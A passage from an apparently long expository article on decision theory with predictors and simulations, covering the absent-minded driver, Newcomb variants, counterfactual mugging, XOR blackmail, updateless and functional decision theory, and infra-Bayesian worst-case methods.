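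Piccione and Rubinstein call the problem *absentminded* because a single trip can pass through the same information set twice. Without absentmindedness, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any randomised one, even if recall is imperfect. Tempting Button has no absentmindedness, because each turn contains exactly one decision in front of a button. If a turn has no real button, the environment simulates the agent in front of one. The decision is real with probability 1/4 and simulated with probability 3/4. Pushing gains 2 if the button is real and loses 2 if it is simulated, for an average loss of 1. An agent that counts simulations as its own decisions therefore never pushes, and it has no reason to randomise.

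Once he is on the road, the driver may want to change his plan. With p = 2/3, he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so when he arrives at an intersection, he should believe with probability 3/5 that it is the first. If he holds this belief fixed and chooses a new p that will apply from here on, the best choice is p = 1/3. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19, less than the plan he made in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein find this paradoxical, because the driver's preferences haven't changed and he always knew that he would reach an intersection.

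They also describe a way out. Let the driver assume that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, whatever he does at this one. The two actions are then worth:

```
exit:       3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4                       = 1.6
continue:   3/5 · (1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1) + 2/5 · 1     = 1.6
```

He has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a best plan always passes this test, though they don't think the assumption behind the test is right in every case. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there was a paradox, because the considerations in the bar and on the road are different. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that one can and should formulate decision problems so that no information set contains two decisions on the same path.

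A plan can pass the test without being best. If the payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, a driver who plans always to exit earns 1. If he continues just once, he expects to exit at the next intersection and earn 0, so he doesn't deviate. But always continuing would earn 2. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* states that, for agents without memory, any policy chosen by updateless decision theory (UDT), which picks the best whole policy, is locally optimal for a causal reasoner with suitable beliefs about where it is. The converse can fail, as it does for this driver.

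In Newcomb's problem, this kind of reasoning leads a causal decision theorist to take one box. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether it is the simulation or the real agent, treats the other's behaviour as fixed, and cares only about the real money. If it is the simulation, taking one box fills the second box and adds $1,000,000. If it is real, taking both boxes adds $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better whenever the agent's probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. Ratifiability as Bell and colleagues define it leads to taking both boxes, because it compares only real actions and treats the prediction as fixed.

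### What finitely many simulations can express

An environment that runs the policy a limited number of times becomes a decision problem with imperfect recall, in which the value of a policy is a polynomial in its action probabilities. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) explains that this value is a sum over the possible endings, where each ending contributes its payoff times the probabilities of the actions that lead to it. The polynomial's degree is therefore at most the number of decisions on the longest path. The paper also proves the converse, that every polynomial in the action probabilities is the value function of some such problem. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) establishes the same connection and draws the decision tree for 3x² + 5xy − 8y² − 1.

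We can use this to tell which environments the method covers. In the version of Halpern's red and blue boxes where the predictor takes ten samples, the value is $1,000 times p(1 − p¹⁰) + (1 − p)p¹⁰. This polynomial has degree 11, one for each of the ten simulated decisions and one for the real decision. In Halpern's original version, the value rises towards $1,000 as p approaches 1, but drops to $0 at p = 1. No polynomial can jump like this, so no fixed number of simulations can replace a predictor who reads the exact probability. For the same reason, no fixed number can replace a predictor who fills Newcomb's second box whenever p is at least 1/2.

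If the environment's response is continuous in the policy's action probabilities, simulations can at least approximate it. An environment can run the policy n times, count how often each action comes up, and respond to the observed frequencies as the original environment would to the true probabilities. The difference between the two responses approaches zero as n grows.

The rewritten problem can still be hard to solve. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find a best policy in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree by working backwards. Tewolde and colleagues show that with imperfect recall, even deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. This holds even for trees of depth 3 with a single information set. Working backwards fails because a choice at one point is also a choice at every other point in the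 same information set.

### Simulations that the agent can watch

An agent can sometimes see the results of simulations without learning whether it is in one itself. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider two AI agents about to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A device first simulates their game and shows them the result. If the simulated agents see no simulation of their own, the real agents can tell that they are real because they have just watched one, and so they defect, as they would without the device.

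The device becomes useful if the simulated agents have one too. At each level, it runs a further simulation with probability q, say 99%, and otherwise runs none, so the chain eventually ends. The agents in the deepest simulation act first, without having seen a simulation. Those one level up see what happened and then act, and so on up to the real agents. Only the real agents' actions determine the payoffs.

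In this order, the levels are the rounds of a repeated game in which only the last round's payoff counts. With rounds numbered from zero, round k is the last with probability q^k(1 − q). Round k has the same weight in an infinitely repeated game with discount factor q, after the weights are normalized to sum to 1, so any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games.

It is now an equilibrium for each agent to cooperate until it sees a defection and defect from then on. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each agent 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6. An agent that defects gains 1 if it is real, which has probability 1 − q. If it is in a simulation, it loses 4, because the agents above it will see what it did. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting whenever q is at least 0.2.

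Each agent knows how many simulations it has watched, and this number is different at each level of the chain, so the agents are not absentminded. Dependence on the policy has therefore become dependence on a visible record of earlier play. The resulting game also has the drawbacks of repeated games. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and so do arrangements in which one agent extorts the other.

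All of this depends on simulations that the agents can't distinguish from reality. Kovarik and colleagues argue that such simulations are possible in principle for AI agents, which perceive the world only as a stream of bits that a simulation could reproduce. In practice, the difficulty depends on the task. Suppose two donors each submit a program that reads a list of numbers (the results of the nested simulations) and outputs the amount to give. The program can't tell whether it is running in a simulation. If the agents had to make the donations from their owners' online bank accounts, someone would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

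### Predictors that learn from past behaviour

A predictor with no access to the agent's program can estimate the policy from what the agent has done so far. Write π̂(h) for the estimate after history h. The environment is then:

```
ν(e | h) = μ(π̂(h) in place of π)  =  μ(e | π̂(h), h)
```

The true policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so this environment is action-dependent for every agent. But it isn't an exact reduction of μ, because the estimate lags whenever the agent changes its behaviour.

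Suppose that an agent faces Newcomb's problem every day. The first box always holds 5, and the second holds either 10 or nothing. The probability that the second box is full equals the share of the last 100 days on which the agent took only that box. An agent that takes only the second box today gives up 5, but it raises the chance of a full box by one percentage point on each of the next 100 days. That increase is worth 0.1 a day, or 10 in total, so a patient agent takes one box. If the agent discounts each day's reward by a factor γ relative to the day before, taking one box is better when γ is above about 0.984.

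The record of the last 100 days is the state of an ordinary Markov decision process, so the Bellman equation holds again and some deterministic policy is optimal. A learner that considers only today's reward will still drift towards taking both boxes, but it now does so because its horizon is too short, and a longer horizon would fix the problem.

The lag gives the agent opportunities it would not have if the predictor read its policy. An agent with a perfect record that switches to taking both boxes gets an average of 15 on the first day and 14.9 on the second, and stays above 10 for 50 days. If the predictor read the agent's policy, the average would fall to 5 at once. And if the agent knows which day will be the last, it does better to take both boxes throughout the final 50 days, because too little time remains for a good record to make up for what it loses by taking only one.

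An estimate from past behaviour also covers only situations that have come up. Drivers who have watched a car in ordinary traffic for a month know little about what it would do in an emergency. They could learn more from other cars of the same type. The environment would still be action-dependent if the whole fleet were treated as one agent with one history.

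## Decision puzzles that need dependence on the policy

Some puzzles about predictors pass the reduction test for deterministic policies, so an action-dependent environment can reproduce them. Others fail the test at the first percept, because what the agent sees depends on a choice it may never get to make. Below, policies are deterministic, and predictors never err unless an error rate is stated.

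### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and can't communicate, but they reason in exactly the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. With b for the copy's action, the environment is:

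```
b ~ π( · | e₁)          e₂ = payoff from a₁ and b
```

In a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, a deterministic agent always makes the same move as the copy, so the policy of cooperating earns $1,000,000 and the policy of defecting earns $1,000. An environment that pays these amounts for the two actions produces the same histories, so no percept depends on a choice the agent did not make. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because defecting earns $1,000 more whichever move the copy makes.

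The reduction depends on both players seeing the same thing. Suppose the rooms have numbers on their doors, so that a policy can prescribe one action in room 1 and another in room 2. The payoff in room 1 then depends on what the agent would have done in room 2, and no action-dependent environment can reproduce that dependence. An agent that always gets room 1 does best with a policy that defects there and cooperates in room 2, which earns $1,001,000. If a coin toss assigns the rooms, that policy averages $500,500, and cooperating in both rooms is best.

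### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city for $1,000, which the agent would have to withdraw on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

| Policy in the city | Chance of a lift | Expected payoff |
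|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | 1% | −$990,000 |

The first percept is either the city or the driver leaving, and the probability of each depends on what the agent would do in the city. An agent that the driver leaves behind never makes the choice in the city. The problem therefore fails the reduction test at the first percept.

Both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing to pay once the agent is in the city. By then the agent knows it has survived, so paying neither causes nor indicates anything good. An agent that follows either theory and can foresee this can't honestly promise to pay, so it usually dies.

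The table assumes that agents know what they would do. A literal lie detector, however, responds to what the agent believes about itself. An agent that sincerely expected to pay but changed its mind in the city would get the lift and keep the money. Two programs with the same policy could differ in such beliefs, so a literal lie detector makes the environment code-dependent.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

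Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem makes both boxes transparent. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box *upon seeing both boxes full*, and otherwise leaves it empty. There are four policies:

| If both are full | If the second is empty | Payoff, perfect predictor | Expected payoff, 99% accuracy |
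|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the second | Take both | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Take only the second | Take only the second | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only the second | $0 | $10,010 |

The first percept, a full or an empty box, depends on what the agent would do if the box were full. With a perfect predictor, an agent that would take both boxes if it saw that box full never sees it full.

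Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem precisely equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's two expected payoffs gives the expected payoffs here, $990,010 and $11,000, which supports their claim. The best policy also earns $10 more than it would with a closed box, because the agent can take the $1,000 whenever it sees that the predictor has wrongly left the second box empty. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) counts this in the policy's favour, since a good theory should do better with more information.

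Most people who consider the problem think an agent facing two full boxes should take both, and causal and evidential decision theory recommend this too. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver in the desert story. They suggest that the story makes death vivid and adds a moral debt to the driver for saving the agent's life.

### Predictions that the agent can defy

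The phrase "upon seeing both boxes full" prevents a contradiction. Suppose that an environment must instead display a true prediction of the agent's very next action, which is either a or b. Whether it can do so depends on how the agent responds to the display:

| Policy | True displays |
|---|---|
| Always do a | "a" |
| Always do b | "b" |
| Do what the display says | "a" and "b" |
| Do the opposite | none |

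No such environment exists for a class of policies that includes the last one. Any prediction the predictor displays to that policy will be false, even if the predictor knows the policy perfectly. For the agent that does what the display says, either prediction would be true, so the description of the environment must include a rule for choosing between them.

Displaying a probability helps only with some agents. Suppose the display gives a probability x for action a, and the agent responds by doing a with probability f(x). The display is correct when f(x) = x. If f is continuous, at least one x satisfies this. But no x is correct for an agent that does a when x is below 1/2 and b otherwise.

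Drescher's predictor avoids the problem by predicting only what the agent would do if both boxes were full. Every policy determines this choice, and filling or emptying the second box doesn't change it. The contrary agent in the last row of the transparent-box table would take both boxes if they were full, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The prediction is still correct, because it was only about the case where both boxes are full.

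The ranking of the four policies depends on the choice of case. If the predictor instead filled the second box for agents that would take only that box upon seeing it *empty*, the contrary agent would go from the worst result to the best, because it would find both boxes full, take both and get $1,001,000.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced this problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a trustworthy being that predicts perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails.

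```
heads (1/2):   e₁ = $10,000 if π pays when asked, otherwise $0
tails (1/2):   e₁ = request for $100
               e₂ = −$100 if a₁ is "pay", otherwise $0
```

If Omega predicts perfectly, the policy of paying is worth (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is still the better policy as long as Omega's probability of predicting correctly on heads is above 50.5%.

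The payment on heads is the percept that depends on an unrealised choice. In the transparent-box problem, an agent with the best policy gives up $1,000 but gets $1,000,000. Here, an agent that pays has just learned that it will get nothing in return. Nesov's agent hears about the game only after the toss, so it cannot justify paying by an earlier commitment. Nesov asks whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning.

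### XOR blackmail

In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, the agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It then sends a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things holds: the house has termites, or the agent would pay upon receiving the letter. The letter explains this rule. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".)

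| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | no letter; loses $1,000,000 | letter; loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | letter; loses $1,000 | no letter; loses nothing |

Refusing is the better policy because paying never prevents damage. If the chance of termites is 1%, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $10,990. The first percept again depends on the policy, since whether the letter arrives depends on how the agent would answer it. An agent that would pay but has termites never receives the letter, so it never makes that choice.

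Evidential decision theory gives the wrong answer here. Given the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound and refusing is proof that it has termites, so an evidential agent pays the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that perfect self-knowledge doesn't help. The agent keeps its money only if it gives paying a probability of zero, in which case it can't consider paying. A causal agent refuses, because its payment can't affect the termites.

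### Two ways to extend evidential decision theory

In Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent-box problem, the agent receives an informative percept before it acts. Everitt and colleagues study how decision theories should handle such sequences. They find that evidential decision theory has two natural extensions. An agent can treat only its next action as evidence about the next percept, or it can also treat the rest of its policy as evidence, up to the end of its lifetime m:

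```
action-evidential:   μ(e_t | h, a_t)
policy-evidential:   μ(e_t | h, a_t, policy from t+1 to m)
```

Under both versions, the agent plans only what it will still want to do when the time comes. Causal decision theory doesn't split this way. A causal agent treats its later actions as interventions, which carry no information about earlier percepts. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probabilities as intervening on the next action.

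Their example is a Newcomb problem in which the agent may look into the second box before choosing. The predictor is 99% accurate, and the agent initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. The values of four policies, in dollars, are:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
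| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The action-evidential agent expects to find a full box half the time, whatever it plans to do afterwards, because looking isn't evidence about the contents. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan as evidence, and its values for the two policies that look, $990,000 and $11,000, match those in the transparent-box table for agents that do the same thing whatever they see. Conditioning on the next action is enough in the copy dilemma and in the closed-box problem, where only the final payoff depends on the choice. When an early percept also depends on a later choice, only the policy-evidential agent takes that dependence into account.

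It still can't take advantage of this. After seeing a full box, it knows that taking both will earn $1,001,000, so it wouldn't carry out a plan to look and then take one box. Both evidential agents therefore refuse to look. The causal agent is indifferent to looking, since it will take both boxes anyway.

Everitt and colleagues also add a doctor to the problem of the cat-loving parasite. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected, which lowers its utility by 10. A doctor will cure it for a fee of 4. An agent that skips the doctor is certain to meet a kitten if healthy and has a 20% chance of meeting one if infected. Infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%. Both evidential agents would choose not to pet a kitten. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays the fee. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet as evidence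 that it is healthy and values skipping the doctor at about −3.5, so it skips the doctor.

That second figure depends on how the model treats agents that meet no kitten. The definition conditions on the set of histories in which the agent's actions fit the policy. An agent that meets no kitten can't violate a policy about kittens, but in the model it still takes a second action, which has no effect and matches the policy with probability 1/2. If that probability were close to 1, infected agents would fit the policy more often than healthy ones. The value of skipping the doctor would fall to about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would pay the fee too. Conditioning directly on "I would not pet a kitten if I met one" would instead lower the chance of infection to 20% and the expected loss to 2.

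The definition therefore captures less than a policy-dependent environment does. In counterfactual mugging, a history in which the coin lands heads fits the policies of paying and refusing equally well, because Omega never makes its request. The agent learns nothing from conditioning on such histories about how its answer on tails affects the payment on heads. An environment that takes π as an input can represent this effect directly.

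### Is the policy with the best payoff the rational one?

Both sides of the main dispute accept the payoffs in these tables. They disagree about what an agent should do once it has seen a full box or heard Omega's request.

Wei Dai's answer, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), became known as updateless decision theory. The agent knows its own source code, S, and receives an input, X, that contains all its memories and sensory data. It considers every program it cares about that runs S on X, or that depends logically on the result, and picks the output that leads to the results it prefers across those programs. Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program with two branches. One runs S on the request and the other runs a prediction of S, so the agent's answer affects the outcome in both. The agent considers both branches when it chooses, even though its input seems to rule one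 out.

A later version chooses the whole policy at once. As McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it out, the agent first calculates the following for every mapping f from inputs to outputs:

```
EU(f) = Σ over E of M(f, E) · U(E)
```

Here E is a possible outcome, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to E if it implements f. The agent finds the best mapping, f*, before it considers any input, and then answers an input X with f*(X). This agent pays Omega and the driver, refuses the termite letter's demand, and leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees two full boxes.

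Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdicts with *functional decision theory*, in which an agent chooses the output of its own decision function that would lead to the best outcome. Their main argument is that agents that would take both transparent boxes almost always find the second one empty. They add that causal and evidential agents would want to be bound to take one box if they had advance notice, whereas an agent that reliably takes one box has no need to be bound. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a causal agent facing the closed-box problem pays $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes, provided that it can sign before the prediction.

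Causal decision theorists grant all of this but deny that it settles the matter. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says that the rational agents mostly leave with $1,000 and the irrational ones with a million. On this view, the table compares agents who had different opportunities, and among agents who face two full boxes, those who take both leave with $1,000 more. A reason to sign a contract also doesn't carry over to an agent that has signed nothing, because leaving $1,000 behind later can't affect the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares report that two causal decision theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that an agent can rationally want to bind itself to one choice and then, if it isn't bound, rationally make the opposite choice.

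In another example from Yudkowsky and Soares, policy selection costs the agent much more. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a damaging secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly starts it against 0.09% of the agents who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so refusing is the better policy. An agent that follows this policy and is blackmailed anyway knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that $1,000 would stop the program, but still doesn't pay. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result. To a causal decision theorist, it looks like a refutation of policy selection, because the agent loses an extra $999,000 by following a policy that saves $100 on average.

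Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the causal argument relies on an incoherent comparison, because it changes the agent's decision while holding fixed a prediction that depends on the same decision function. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator gives a different answer to 6288 + 1048 while the sum stays the same. This is persuasive for a perfect predictor, since nobody ever takes both full boxes from one. It is weaker at 99% accuracy, because some agents do take both full boxes and leave with $1,001,000. The functional theory also relies on an odd comparison, since an agent looking at a full box evaluates taking both by imagining that the box is probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about a function returning an output that it doesn't return.

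They also reject the complaint, which they attribute to Lewis and to Gibbard and Harper, that these problems punish rational agents. They call a problem *fair* if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, not on how it reaches its decisions. They know of no fair problem in which their theory loses to a rival, but they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, an environment could contain a copy of a functional agent and punish any agent that acts as the copy does. That seems unfair to functional agents, even though the environment responds only to actions.

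Paying in counterfactual mugging is harder to defend by its results, because the agent that pays knowingly loses $100. A variant in the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging* removes this loss. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
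| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Pay on neither | $0 | $0 |

An agent that always pays ends up richer than one that never does, however the coin lands. But a causal decision theorist can point out that on heads, refusing saves $100 regardless of what the agent would have done on tails. The game amounts to a prisoner's dilemma between the agent on heads and the agent on tails.

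Policy selection also needs a starting point from which to judge policies. Another commenter imagines "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega. If a share p of encounters are with No-mega and the rest are with Omega, paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent weighs the two beings as it would have before meeting either, so it can't use the reply that an agent that has met Omega can be nearly certain that Omega exists and has no reason to believe in No-mega. A commenter also notes that an agent built with preferences and beliefs that cover only the world where the coin landed tails has no reason to pay.

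Some proposals reach the same verdicts as policy selection for different reasons. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a policy-based causal theory, in which predictors and simulations respond to the agent's policy and the agent declines to condition on some of its observations. Barnett considers this a virtue when an agent needs to give reliable assurances, as the hitchhiker does. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats paying as cooperation with one's past self, which need not be part of a theory of rational choice.

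The disagreement matters less to someone designing an agent. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, notes that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend that an agent modify itself to follow a slightly different theory, so a designer who accepts either may have reason to build an AI system that follows a different theory. Even a causal decision theorist can choose a program that will leave the $1,000 behind, if they choose it before the prediction is made.

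## Replacing the predictor with worst-case uncertainty

Freezing a predictor's response at one policy produces an ordinary environment, but the predictor in it then responds to every other policy as if it were the frozen one. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel, who writes as Diffractor, and Kosoy keep all the frozen environments, one for each prediction the predictor might have made. The agent doesn't know which one it is in, so it plans for the worst case. An extra rule makes wrong predictions extremely good for the agent, so in many problems the worst case is the one where the predictor is right.

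### Sets of probabilities

Someone may know that an event has a probability between 0.3 and 0.45 but have no grounds for picking a number in that range. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, which an infra-Bayesian agent represents with a set of probability distributions. The *worst-case value* of a policy is its lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set, and the agent chooses the policy whose worst-case value is highest. The sets are convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their members. Including the mixtures doesn't change the worst case, because a mixture's expected reward lies between those of its parts.

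In an example from Aryal and colleagues, an agent chooses between two levers that pay either 1 or nothing. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities on every turn. The worst-case values are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent pulls the second lever. A Bayesian agent must first decide how likely each pair of probabilities is, and its choice of lever can depend on that decision.

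In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave a reason not to simply average over the set. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the agent believes only that every second bit is 0. The set of all distributions with this property leaves the other bits completely open. Any average the agent can compute gives those bits definite probabilities, so the agent would in effect be certain that they follow a pattern simple enough for it to compute. A predictor that can simulate the agent is usually too complex for the agent to simulate, so the agent has reason to leave the predictor's behaviour open too.

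An agent can also consider several of these sets as rival hypotheses, with a probability for each. It then averages their worst-case values.

### Predictions that the agent can refute

Let μ be a policy-dependent environment. For each deterministic policy ρ, define an environment in which the predictor has already predicted ρ:

```
μ_ρ(e | h) = μ(e | ρ, h)    as long as every action agrees with ρ
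Nirvana                     as soon as an action differs from ρ
```

*Nirvana* is an imaginary state with infinite reward. Since ρ is fixed, each μ_ρ is action-dependent. Appel and Kosoy imagine an adversary, "Murphy", who sees the agent's policy π and picks the ρ that minimizes the agent's expected reward. Any chance of Nirvana makes the expected reward infinite, so Murphy avoids every prediction that the agent might refute. If this rules out every wrong prediction, he has to pick ρ = π, and the agent gets exactly what π would earn in μ.

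In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads to agents that would have paid. There are two possible predictions:

| Agent's policy | Omega predicted "pay" | Omega predicted "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | (10,000 − 100)/2 = 4,950 | infinite | 4,950 |
| Refuse | infinite | 0 | 0 |

If Omega wrongly predicted "refuse", an agent that pays gets nothing on heads but reaches Nirvana on tails. The worst-case value is therefore $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent pays.

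This construction works only for deterministic policies. An agent that decided by flipping a coin would have some chance of refuting either prediction, so its worst-case value would be infinite. Appel and Kosoy therefore treat randomising as an action in which the agent requests bits from a random-number generator in the environment and acts on them. The generator may be biased or missing, and the predictor may be able to read it.

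### When the agent can't refute a prediction

The method fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes if the predictor is perfect. The predictor fills the second box if the agent would take only that box after seeing both boxes full.

| If both are full | If the second is empty | Payoff, correct prediction | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the second | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
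| Take only the second | Take only the second | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take only the second | $0 | $0 |

Suppose an agent has the policy in the first row, but the predictor wrongly predicts that it would take both boxes whatever it saw. The second box is then empty, so the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. The prediction was wrong only about what the agent would do if it saw a full box. Because the agent never sees one, it can't refute the prediction and doesn't reach Nirvana. The policy's worst-case value is therefore $1,000, the same as for always taking both boxes, so the agent has no reason under this method to prefer the policy that earns a million.

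A small chance of error solves the problem. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the agent may see a full box or an empty one, with at least a 1% chance of each, whatever the prediction. Every wrong prediction therefore has some chance of being refuted, and even a 1% chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. Murphy has to predict correctly, so the agent chooses the best policy, which is to take only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty.

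Appel and Kosoy also have a version for perfect predictors. It labels some events of probability zero as "possible", and Murphy avoids Nirvana if it is labeled possible, even if its probability is zero.

### Pseudocausal problems

We can state exactly when the method works. If π agrees with ρ on every history that ρ can reach, an agent with policy π can't refute the prediction ρ. By the argument for action-dependent environments, it then produces the same histories as ρ and earns the same reward. Its worst-case value is therefore:

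```
W(π) = minimum of V(ρ, μ) over every prediction ρ that π can't refute
```

The minimum includes ρ = π, so W(π) is never higher than what π actually earns. The method fails when following a good policy can't disprove the prediction that the agent follows a worse one.

A problem is *pseudocausal* if what happens doesn't depend on the agent's choices in situations that have probability zero. We can then describe the problem without mentioning the agent's policy, as a set of possible histories, some of which the agent can rule out by its actions. In counterfactual mugging, for example, paying on tails rules out the possibility that Omega expected a refusal.

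Appel and Kosoy classify the puzzles as follows:

| Problem | Pseudocausal? | What can refute a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | yes | the choice of boxes |
| Death in Damascus | yes | the choice of city |
| Counterfactual mugging | yes | the answer to Omega's request, on tails |
| XOR blackmail | yes | the answer to the letter |
| Transparent boxes, imperfect predictor | yes | the choice in front of either a full or an empty box |
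| Transparent boxes, perfect predictor | no | nothing, if the box is wrongly empty and the agent acts as predicted |

Counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail both fail the reduction test, so replacing either one takes a set of action-dependent environments, judged by its worst case, rather than a single environment. Tempting Button is also pseudocausal. Every room might have had a button, so an agent that never pushes one would have a positive probability of refuting any prediction that it would push one.

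Perfect predictors cause trouble only when an agent gives up something in a good situation so that the situation can arise. Parfit's hitchhiker has this structure if the driver predicts perfectly, since an agent left in the desert can't show that it would have paid. Appel and Kosoy see no difficulty when an agent makes a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, as when it refuses to pay a blackmailer. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment and makes her threat, the agent proves her wrong by refusing.

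Kosoy suggested on AXRP that pseudocausality could serve as a fairness condition, since no agent can succeed at every problem that someone might design against it. This would be stricter than Yudkowsky and Soares want, because it excludes transparent boxes with a perfect predictor.

### Keeping to the plan after an observation

The agent in counterfactual mugging chose to pay before it knew how the coin landed. Suppose it now hears Omega's request and updates each distribution in the usual way, discarding everything that would have happened on heads. Paying then has a worst-case value of −$100 and refusing a worst-case value of $0, so the agent changes its mind and refuses.

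To prevent this, Appel and Kosoy attach two numbers to each distribution. The weight λ records how likely the distribution made the observations so far, and the constant b records the expected reward from the branches that those observations have ruled out. The agent values a policy at λ × (expected reward from here on) + b, again taking the worst case. After the request, λ is 1/2 for both predictions:

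| Agent's action | Predicted "pay", b = 5,000 | Predicted "refuse", b = 0 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5,000 − 50 = 4,950 | infinite | 4,950 |
| Refuse | infinite | 0 | 0 |

These are the values from before the toss, so the agent still pays. In general, b also depends on what the agent would have done in the other branches, so the agent has to know its own policy there. Appel and Kosoy admit this is unrealistic.

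### Policy-selection environments and updateless choice

Appel and Kosoy define a *policy-selection environment* as a function that takes a deterministic policy, a history and an action, and gives a probability distribution over the next observation. This is the policy-dependent grade with an added continuity condition, which requires that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on what happens now. More precisely, for any tolerance there is a number n such that any two policies that agree for the first n steps give probabilities within that tolerance of each other.

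For example, suppose that an agent faces Newcomb's problem every day forever. Omega can fill today's box on the condition that the agent would take one box on each of the next 100 days. But the condition cannot cover every future day, because a change in what the agent would do a million days from now would then affect today's box.

Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. Without it, an environment could give a reward of 1 − 1/n at the start to an agent that would first take both boxes on day n, and no reward to an agent that would never take both. Any policy that earns a reward could then be improved by waiting one more day.

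Their theorem concerns a set S of policy-selection environments that all meet the continuity condition with the same n for each tolerance. One can translate S into an infra-Bayesian hypothesis for which, whatever the agent's utility function, the best policies are exactly those that maximise:

```
worst case over μ in S of V(π, μ)
```

If S contains only one environment, the agent chooses as updateless decision theory would. The theorem covers transparent boxes with a perfect predictor, because the hypothesis directly assigns a set of distributions to each policy, without using Nirvana. The theorem assumes that the agent remembers its history, so it doesn't cover the absent-minded driver.

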